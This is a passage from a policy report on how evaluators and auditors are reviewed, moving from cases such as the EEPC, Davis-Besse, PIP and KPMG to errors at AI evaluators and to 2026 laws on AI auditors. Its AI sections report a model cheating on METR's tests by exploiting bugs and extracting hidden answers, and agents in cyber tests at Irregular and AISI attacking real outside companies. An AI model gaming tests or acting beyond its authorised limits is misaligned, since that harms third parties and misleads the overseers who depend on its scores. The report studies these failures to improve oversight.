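This time the EEPC disagreed with the last two recommendations and gave no clear answer on the first.

The follow-up took five years. In the New York City Comptroller's *Follow-Up Audit on the Equal Employment Practices Commission's Compliance* (2025), auditors compared the EEPC's list of agencies with their own and matched the agencies to final determinations, which give the EEPC's conclusions. They picked 40 of the 146 determinations from 2018 to 2021 at random and traced them to the EEPC's plans, annual reports and website. They also watched staff retrieve the files for ten audits from 2023.

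The EEPC had since audited all 27 agencies it had missed. It had also covered all 143 agencies on its list for 2018 to 2021 and was on track for the next period, so the Comptroller rated all three recommendations "implemented". The EEPC kept missing its target after agreeing in 2009 but met it after objecting in 2020, which suggests that an agency's first reaction to a recommendation is a poor guide to whether it will act on it.

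The EEPC carried out the second recommendation only because the Comptroller's auditors came back to check. It had accepted the Comptroller's view that an audit is complete when the final determination comes out, but it had not asked the Law Department. Then, in January 2025, the EEPC's director suggested counting audits that had only been started. That would have counted the audits of the Mayor's Office and the City Council that began in 2006 towards the target for 2005 to 2008, though nobody ever finished them. The Comptroller's auditors asked the EEPC to get a legal opinion, and the Law Department said the Comptroller's reading was reasonable.

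The auditors also found a new problem. None of the 124 determinations they reviewed from 2022 onwards were on the EEPC's website, and 10 of the 40 in the older sample were missing too. The EEPC also had no written procedure for planning audits. It had not written down its decision about when an audit is complete, so a new director could easily reverse it.

The follow-up gives good evidence that the EEPC now does its audits, but not that it does them well, because the Comptroller's staff did not redo any. Each four-year cycle also covers only one subject. From 2018 to 2021 it was sexual harassment, so the EEPC could have audited an agency and missed unfair hiring. In the current cycle, the EEPC's records show that agencies carried out 353 of the 395 corrections it required by the end of 2024. Many of these were steps like training recruiters or appointing a career counsellor. To find out whether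 hiring became fairer, somebody would have to examine who applied and who got the jobs.

### Davis-Besse and the rating that stayed green

The NRC had plenty of evidence at Davis-Besse but did too little with it. Boric acid clogged the plant's radiation monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. In inspection reports from 1999, the NRC called the clogging and rust a "distraction to plant personnel", according to GAO.

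The agency had also known about the danger for years. In 1993, it accepted the industry's view that routine inspections would reveal a leak before boric acid did much damage to the reactor's lid. But tests had suggested that solutions of the acid could eat away about 4 inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the plants' instruments to measure directly. Few NRC staff knew about these results, according to the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

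Plants with good records got much less attention at the regional office's assessment meetings, and the office's managers were busy with plants that were doing badly. A good rating therefore made inspectors less likely to find the problems that would have lowered it.

Workers found the hole in the reactor lid by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. They were repairing a cracked tube when it tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have held for another 2 to 13 months.

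A measure that is always green may be green because everything is fine, but readers of a review report should still be suspicious of it. They should ask when it last changed colour, and whether it did so before people learned of the problem in some other way. If the measure has never given an early warning, its green status is weak evidence that there is no problem.

### PIP and the certifier's explanation

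Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The European system relied on private certifiers, known as notified bodies, which manufacturers chose and paid. PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the certifier arrived, and the quality system it saw looked acceptable. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010,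 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. The Court also held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French courts reached conflicting decisions on whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. But catching manufacturers who lie is one of the main reasons to have a certifier, so a good reviewer would also have asked why the deception worked for so long.

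Another warning sign is therefore an organisation that always blames its failures on outside causes. The EEPC blamed its empty website on a crash at another agency and on staff losses during the pandemic, and the NRC blamed most of its red metrics on a government shutdown. Both explanations may well be right. Readers should count how many of an organisation's last ten or so failures it traced to its own methods. The NRC's task force did well on this test, because two of the three main reasons it gave for the failure at Davis-Besse included mistakes by the NRC.

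The EU responded to the scandal partly by reviewing the certifiers more closely. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in "joint assessments" of the certifiers. The Commission also recommended that certifiers make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every three years. A 2017 regulation made joint assessments permanent and required unannounced visits at least once every five years.

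Within a few years, the number of certifiers for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. The joint assessments probably contributed, but so did mergers and rising costs. The drop also doesn't show whether the remaining certifiers would catch another fraud like PIP's. A joint assessment mainly examines a certifier's staff, procedures and files. To test whether the certifier can detect fraud, assessors would have to make unannounced visits to some of its clients and compare what they find with the certifier's reports.

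### KPMG and the leaked list

In 2015, after doing badly in PCAOB inspections, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Others at the PCAOB later leaked more. In 2016, senior KPMG staff used a list of the audits due for inspection to review them again before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, described the scheme in a 2019 order. KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million.

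The inspectors saw files that KPMG had specially reviewed, so they learned less about its ordinary work. The inspections did not expose the scheme, which ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner who had heard about the next list reported it within the firm.

A review report should state how reviewers chose the sample and who knew about it beforehand. Reviewers can also keep part of the sample secret until the day they arrive. Suppose they find serious faults in 8 of 40 audits whose selection was announced in advance (20 percent) and in 5 of 10 chosen on the day (50 percent). Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in 15, so the result is reason to suspect that advance notice mattered, but ten surprise cases are too few to confirm it.

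The SEC's order also describes a correction that some staff evaded. After earlier audit failures, the SEC had required KPMG to provide extra training. Some of KPMG's auditors shared answers to training exams, including exams for the required courses. Others changed the pass mark on exams, and some passed with fewer than 25 percent of their answers right. Anyone who checked only whether staff had passed would have thought the training had worked.

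### Does reviewing change anything?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual that reassures people without informing them. Auditors can't examine everything, so they often check whether an organisation has a system for checking itself. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want. When a scandal follows, people demand more auditing but rarely ask whether auditing works.

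Power's criticism fits the PIP scandal fairly well. TÜV Rheinland audited the company's quality system, the system looked fine, and the EU responded to the scandal with more visits and more reviews of certifiers. Periodic reviews of evaluators are especially open to this criticism because they are one step further from the factory or the hospital.

But some reviews clearly change behavior. The new system in Gujarat, which included repeat measurements, made pollution auditors more truthful and reduced pollution. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment on road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Officials in some villages learned beforehand that the government would definitely audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. The share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points. Olken had engineers dig up samples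 of the finished roads to estimate their real cost, so better paperwork can't explain the result. But officials also hired more of their relatives, so some of the abuse may have shifted to forms that auditors were less likely to notice.

Olken's auditors checked the people doing the work, so Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) is more relevant to reviews of evaluators. It compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of whom worked in countries that did not let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This suggests that even the prospect of a review makes evaluators more willing to report bad news. But inspection access was not assigned at random, so other differences between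 the auditors could explain part of the result.

There is much less evidence for periodic reviews of safety regulators. Peer reviews of nuclear regulators produce long lists of completed recommendations, but no comparable experiment shows that the regulators then miss fewer problems. The EEPC's record is encouraging, since the share of agencies it audited on time rose from 65 percent in 2005–2008 to 81 percent in 2013–2016 and 100 percent in 2018–2021. But the EEPC is only one organisation, which the Comptroller has audited at least seven times since 1997. It also changed how it did its audits, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reviews.

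A reviewer with many organisations to cover could, at little extra cost, get better evidence of whether its reviews work. If it has 40 certifiers to review over four years, it can draw lots to decide which go first. After two years, it could send inspectors to repeat some work by the 20 it has reviewed and the 20 still waiting. If the reviews work, the reviewed certifiers should be missing fewer problems.

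## Errors found at AI evaluators, and what revealed them

There are too few AI evaluators for an experiment like that, so the best evidence of how their errors are discovered comes from actual cases. Several became public in 2026. Most were mistakes in a test's scores, but in some cases the test went beyond its intended limits and reached real companies.

### METR's flattened curves

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To calculate it, METR runs a model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the curve-fitting software also penalised steepness, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR (2026).

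A small change in steepness can matter this much because of the shape of the curve. If p is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β is the steepness, then

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose a strong model passes 80 percent of one-hour tasks. With a steepness of 0.6, its horizon is 10.1 hours. Flattening the curve to a steepness of 0.55, while keeping it through the same point, raises the horizon to 12.4 hours. For a weak model that passes 20 percent of one-minute tasks, the same flattening cuts the horizon from about 6 seconds to 5. The mistake therefore overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

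The effect was modest. If time horizons double every four months, 20 percent amounts to five to six weeks of progress, and METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The penalty was probably there from the beginning, which would make it an original defect rather than drift, although METR doesn't say when it began or who noticed it. It distorted the top results more as models improved, because the best models were approaching the end of the task set, where few tasks constrain the curve.

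METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Anyone who ran the code would have repeated the mistake, but a reviewer who wrote a new analysis from METR's description of the method would probably have noticed that the numbers didn't match.

After the correction, METR looked for other weaknesses and found some that matter more than the penalty did. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model in METR's results, had a horizon of 12 hours. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours despite the better performance, because the curve no longer had to flatten to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to just over 7 hours.

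The task lengths are uncertain too. METR (2026) reports that it had measured how long people need for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. The rest are estimates, and METR thinks 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, which would make the best models' horizons too high.

### Three figures for one model

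In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

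| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) published all three figures and warned that none is a robust measurement. METR found the problem before publishing and explained it, so this isn't really an error, but it shows how much an evaluator could change a result by changing one rule. If METR had counted cheating as failure for last year's models and as success for this one, its chart would have shown a jump of more than twentyfold that had nothing to do with ability.

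Keeping the rule the same isn't enough to keep scores comparable, because its effect depends on how much cheating METR notices. METR flags suspicious runs with software and has several people check them. It improved the software in early 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Better detection turns some passes into failures, so a new model may get a lower score than an old one that cheated just as much. This would be method drift in the strict sense. METR could measure it by running its current software on stored transcripts from older models.

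OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, which also raises a question about METR's independence. METR understood the approval as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

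METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a reviewer should ask for those scores and for an account of how OpenAI obtained them.

### FrontierMath's wrong answers

A much larger defect affected FrontierMath, the set of maths problems that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

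Epoch AI had already looked for errors when it announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. It didn't give the size of the subsample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a low figure. If 42 percent of the problems were faulty, even a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 tries.

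Epoch AI did something close to re-performance on a random sample, as it should have, but the result was falsely reassuring. Problems added later don't seem to explain this. In Tier 4, an expansion set of very difficult problems, 19 of 50 needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of the other 300. The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors, which Epoch AI describes as small but critical. They were experts checking other experts' work, and they may have overlooked the same kinds of slip.

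About 19 months after the announcement, Epoch AI used AI models to check the FrontierMath problems, and they flagged fatal errors in about a third. Human experts then reviewed the set. Before they had finished, and a month before it had corrected scores, Epoch AI posted a notice on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that most of the flags were probably valid.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. The original scores were therefore still a fair guide to which model was best, but they badly understated how good the models were. For example, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3. If right answers to all the faulty problems were marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 57 percent, so GPT-5.4 Pro may have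 solved nearly nine in ten of the sound problems.

The same report includes a simple independence check. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the rest. On Tier 4, the figures were 25 and 55 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems on Tiers 1–3 and 20 on Tier 4, so only a large difference could have reached significance.

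### Two coding tests and the company that audited them

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to repair a fault in the software, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of its own work on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and stopped using the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's older models had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the model had no way of knowing, such as the exact name of a new function.

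The 82 faulty problems are 16 percent of the whole set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. If 16 percent of problems are practically impossible, an honest model can't score much above 84 percent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and this apparent slowdown was partly due to scores nearing that limit.

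OpenAI's own models are judged by this test, and the way it chose problems to audit made the audit good at finding errors that understated models' ability but bad at finding errors that overstated it. If a hidden test is too strict, models fail the problem and it ends up among the 138 that OpenAI audited, but if the test is too lenient, models pass and OpenAI would rarely have looked at it. An organisation that doesn't sell models could check a random sample of 60 of the other 362 problems.

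OpenAI's second finding was embarrassing for developers, including OpenAI itself. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so OpenAI suspected that the model had been trained on the answers. It then questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of some problems. The solutions were on the internet, and the models had evidently been trained on them.

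The faulty tests were a defect from the start and went uncorrected for 18 months. The leaked answers are harder to classify. They became a bigger problem over time as models learned them, but OpenAI had not changed how it measured models, and an archived model would still have got its old score.

OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public problems. It had checked the benchmark for leaked answers but apparently not thoroughly for faulty problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 27.4 percent of the problems, and human engineers found them in 34.1 percent. The audit looked for faults that would wrongly pass a solution as well as faults that would wrongly fail one. For 9.4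 percent of the problems, the engineers' most common judgment was that the tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

Datacurve, which makes a competing test, found that SWE-bench Pro's automatic graders had given the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, but its figure is close to OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

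One check failed to reveal flaws in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran GPT-5.4 on it to validate its own setup and got the scores that OpenAI had reported, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The match was useful evidence that both organizations had run the test correctly, but not that the benchmark's problems were sound.

### Tests that reached real companies

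Some evaluators test models' hacking ability by letting them attack practice targets. The evaluator has to make sure the model attacks nothing else. In 2026, at least two evaluators failed to do this.

Irregular, a private company based in Tel Aviv, runs such tests for several developers. In August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had then exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also got into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026).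 Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

Anthropic discovered its incidents by reading the transcripts. It began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By Friday it had found three incidents, and on Monday it told Irregular and the three organisations. If two days of reading were enough, Irregular could have found the problem much sooner by reading a few transcripts after each test. Anthropic should have called the three organisations on Friday, because they might have needed to secure their systems over the weekend.

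Irregular told Reuters that the Meta incident came from the "exact same evaluation", apparently the one behind the incidents already disclosed. If so, one mistake at one evaluator affected several developers. An evaluator with many clients therefore has a duty to warn all of them on the day it learns of a fault. Meta's incident became public about ten days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, and Google's did not become public until September, though Meta and Google may have known about the fault earlier.

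Irregular later published its own account, saying it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. The Record showed the account to outside experts. One of them, Professor Woodward, thought this claim was probably true but potentially misleading, because the customers were the AI developers and the victims were other companies. Irregular also said it had no "current open issues". A reviewer could test that claim by trying to load a harmless outside web page from inside each test environment. If the page loads, the environment isn't sealed. An evaluator could run the same check automatically before every test.

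In the other case, UK AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that unusual data transfers were leaving its research systems. According to AISI, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 test runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the activity had begun on 25 July, none of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

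AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to Out-Law, AISI listed this among five possible contributing factors, along with switching off some of the models' safeguards and not spelling out the limits to the agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. ComplexDiscovery rightly distinguishes an agent that escapes from a sealed test from one that exceeds its instructions. Irregular needed to keep its tests sealed, while AISI, which had chosen an open test, needed to tell the agents what was off limits and watch them closely.

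A short trial with somebody watching would probably have revealed AISI's problem. If 10 in 122 runs go wrong, the chance of seeing at least one such run in 30 is 1 − (112/122)^30, or 92 percent. This assumes the trial uses the same models and challenges.

AISI handled the aftermath fairly well. Its own staff discovered the incident, and about a week later it published an account that included its mistakes. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work (AISI, 2026). A reviewer should still test whether the changes work by repeating the challenge with simulated outside targets and counting how often agents go after them.

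Somebody also has to check the scores from the affected runs at both evaluators. A model that spends its time on a real company's systems isn't doing the exercise, and one with unexpected internet access may find help that other models didn't have.

### Which checks would have found them sooner?

These errors are a biased sample, because they come mostly from evaluators that publish their methods. METR releases its code, Epoch AI keeps a public changelog, and AISI published a 35-page report on its own failure. Suppose one evaluator makes 10 errors and publishes enough for outsiders to find 8, while another makes 30 but publishes only its scores, so outsiders find only 1. Counting known errors would wrongly make the second evaluator look more reliable.

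Some kinds of error are also more likely to be discovered than others. Developers complain about tests that are too strict, and hacked companies may notice an intruder. Few outsiders can tell when an evaluator has become lenient or dropped a subject to please a client. The table contains no clear case of method drift or independence drift, but this is weak evidence that they are rare.

It also makes reference sets look less useful than they may be. Most of these methods had stayed the same while the models improved, so rerunning an archived model would have revealed nothing. An evaluator that does catch drift this way may fix it before anyone else finds out.

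In the table, running the same software again doesn't count as re-performance.

| Error | Type | What revealed it | Re-performance | Reference set | Proficiency test | Independence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's flattened curves | Defect, probably from the start | Unknown; METR corrected it | Yes, with a newly written analysis | No | Yes, if several teams analyse the same data | No |
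| METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol | Unstable measurement | METR's checks for cheating, before publication | No | No | No | No, but it would flag OpenAI's right of approval |
| FrontierMath's faulty problems | Defect from the start | AI-assisted review, then human experts | Yes, but only with a different kind of reviewer | No | No | No |
| SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests | Defect from the start | OpenAI's audit of problems its model failed | Yes | No | No | No, but it would question which problems OpenAI audited |
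| SWE-bench Verified's leaked answers | Same test, changed models | A model solved nearly impossible problems | Possibly, from the transcripts | Only if it included unpublished problems | No | No |
| SWE-bench Pro's faulty problems | Defect from the start | Audits by OpenAI and a competitor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irregular's unsealed tests | Containment failure | Transcripts, in Anthropic's case | Yes, from a few early transcripts | No | No | No |
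| AISI's unauthorised actions | Containment failure | AISI's security team | Yes, in a closely watched trial | No | No | No |

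## Who reviews AI evaluators now, and what is missing

As far as anyone has disclosed, no law required the checks that revealed these errors. Laws passed in 2026 require much more checking of AI developers but impose far fewer requirements on the evaluators who do it. A state can require every large developer to hire an auditor each year without anyone finding out whether the auditors are any good.

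### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has the strictest rule for developers, SB 315. The legislature passed it in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it in July, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the company has complied with the rules on frameworks and risk reports.

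The auditor gets some useful protections. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat, and can hire a more lenient one next year. An auditor that wants the next contract therefore has a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee.

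Nobody has to review the auditor's work. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" but doesn't name anyone to judge it, so in practice the developer will decide first. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, but the Act has no penalty for an auditor that does a careless job.

State officials would also find it hard to repeat an audit. They receive a redacted copy of the report, and the developer may also redact anything more they request. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to keep its working papers. Much of the evidence could therefore remain only in the developer's files.

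Evaluators such as METR, which test models rather than audit companies, get even less scrutiny. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must state in its report on each new model to what extent evaluators were involved. An auditor could confirm that the developer hired an evaluator as promised without checking whether the evaluator's tests worked.

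Illinois could add a review of AI audits fairly easily. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report annually on AI incidents and may recommend changes to the Act. The agency could also choose two audits at random, pay another firm to repeat part of each, and publish the differences. It would need the developers' consent or a change in the law to get the unredacted material.

### Two laws in California

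California comes closer to reviewing the evaluators themselves. On 9 September 2026 it enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which give the work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

SB 813 creates an official status for AI auditors, "independent verification organization". The office of state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the responsible agency until January 2028 to set the criteria. Applicants must show their qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

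An organisation with this status must report to the agency and the legislature every year, summarising its methods, describing any change in its governance or funding that affects its independence, and updating the information in its application. This requirement is the best idea in any of these laws because it is almost a yearly self-report on drift in methods and independence.

The weakness is that the organisation has to report its changes but doesn't have to measure their effects. It could report that it has replaced its automated grader without mentioning that the new one accepts twice as many harmful answers, and the agency doesn't have to check. The agency can suspend or end the organisation's status for reasons that include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. The law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, but sets no date for re-examining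 an organisation it has accepted.

Developers don't have to hire any of these organisations. They have some incentive to, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. But a developer that wants an audit mainly for use in court has little reason to look for the strictest auditor.

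From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone not on a public register from selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Ordinary tests of what a model can do probably don't count as such audits, so the law may not affect most of METR's or Apollo Research's work.

Registered auditors must keep the evidence for their conclusions for ten years, so someone could redo an old audit. Illinois doesn't require this. Registered auditors must also explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or reliability of their methods, but this rule doesn't affect auditors that make no such claims.

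The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or object. Complaints are a poor way to find hidden violations, as New York found with its law on hiring tools. The auditor's employees are the most promising source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report misconduct.

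The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the developer days after signing a favourable report. A person who was responsible for a system at a developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead.

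### The EU and the government institutes

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. The Commission must assess how well the Office functions and whether it needs more powers or resources, then report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.

The Office is part of the Commission, so this is a self-assessment, though two outside institutions will read it. The questions are mostly about resources and powers, and the Commission could answer all of them without checking whether the Office had judged any model correctly. The article sets only one date for evaluating the Office, although wider reviews of the Act happen every four years.

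The AI Act also relies on notified bodies, the kind of private certifier that failed to catch PIP's implants, to certify some high-risk AI systems. National authorities approve and monitor them, and the Commission must investigate if there is reason to doubt a certifier's competence. It can eventually take away the certifier's status if the national authority doesn't act. This is a serious power, but the problems a certifier misses seldom give anyone reason to doubt its competence.

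The British and American institutes have the same auditors as other public bodies. The National Audit Office and parliamentary committees can examine the British institute, and GAO, congressional committees and the Commerce Department's inspector general can examine the American one. The European Court of Auditors can examine the Commission's work on AI, as it did the Commission's work on nuclear safety. But these bodies choose most of their subjects or take requests from legislators. Without a scheduled technical review, years could pass before anyone outside an institute repeated one of its tests.

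| Law | Who reviews the evaluator | Criteria | How often | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the AI Office | The Commission, which includes the Office | Functioning, powers and resources | By August 2028 | Its own files | A report to Parliament and the Council |
| EU AI Act, for certifiers | National authorities, and the Commission in cases of doubt | The Act's requirements for certifiers | Monitoring, plus investigations in cases of doubt | The certifier's relevant documents | Restriction, suspension or loss of status |
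| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | None | Never | None | None |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Due by 2028 | On application, then a yearly self-report | The application and the yearly report | Suspension or loss of status |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | Rules on independence, competence and reporting | After a complaint | Information needed for the investigation | Removal from the register, or referral to the attorney general |

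None of these laws requires a reviewer to repeat a sample of the evaluator's work on a schedule.

### What evaluators have agreed to do voluntarily

Government institutes have also published advice on how to run tests. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Following it would make their work much easier to review.

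It advises them to number every version of a test and to keep complete records of what the model received and produced, along with the automated grader's records, the exact version of the code and the settings. Evaluators can then re-mark old transcripts later with a new grader, which they couldn't do if they had kept only average scores.

The document also recommends dividing a test's questions into three sets. The evaluator uses two to five questions to get a rough sense of how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent to adjust its prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. This keeps the evaluator from tuning its prompts to the questions used for the final score. A reviewer could check the dates in the records to see whether anyone ran those questions before the adjustments were finished.

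The split makes the final score less precise, though. If a test has 200 questions, only 40 to 60 are left for that score. For a model that gets half of them right, a score based on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for all 200. According to the document, the percentages are only a starting point, and a very large test doesn't need such a big set for adjustments.

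One of its recommendations is sensible but could weaken an evaluator's independence if staff apply it carelessly. Evaluators are asked to check whether early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate large differences, in case a hosting company is running a degraded copy of the model. Suppose a developer reports 80 percent, and the evaluator's first result is 70. Staff look for a fault, find one, correct it and get 78. If the first result had been 80, they might not have looked, even if a different fault had raised the score by 10 points. Over many tests, their results would drift towards the developers' figures. Evaluators should therefore look just as hard for faults in a random sample of results that agree.

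The document covers ready-made automated tests of models. It excludes the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, and most of the special problems of testing AI agents. It also doesn't suggest that anyone should review the evaluator, so an evaluator can claim to follow all of the advice without anyone checking.

### A supervisor for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues make the most complete proposal for filling this gap. They want a body for AI that resembles the PCAOB, the US audit watchdog. It would be a non-profit with powers granted by the government. It would write standards for AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious violations. The government would have the final say over the standards.

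They prefer a non-profit to an ordinary government agency because it could pay higher salaries and change its methods faster. Salaries matter a lot in AI, where developers compete for the same people. The proposal also calls for research into inspection methods that are hard to game, such as having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. That would be stricter than the PCAOB's inspections, which only review the auditor's files.

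Accreditation would have several levels. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates would cover specialties such as cybersecurity or biological risks. Whole organisations could also be accredited, based on their staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit, so the system wouldn't exclude skilled hackers who don't want to take exams.

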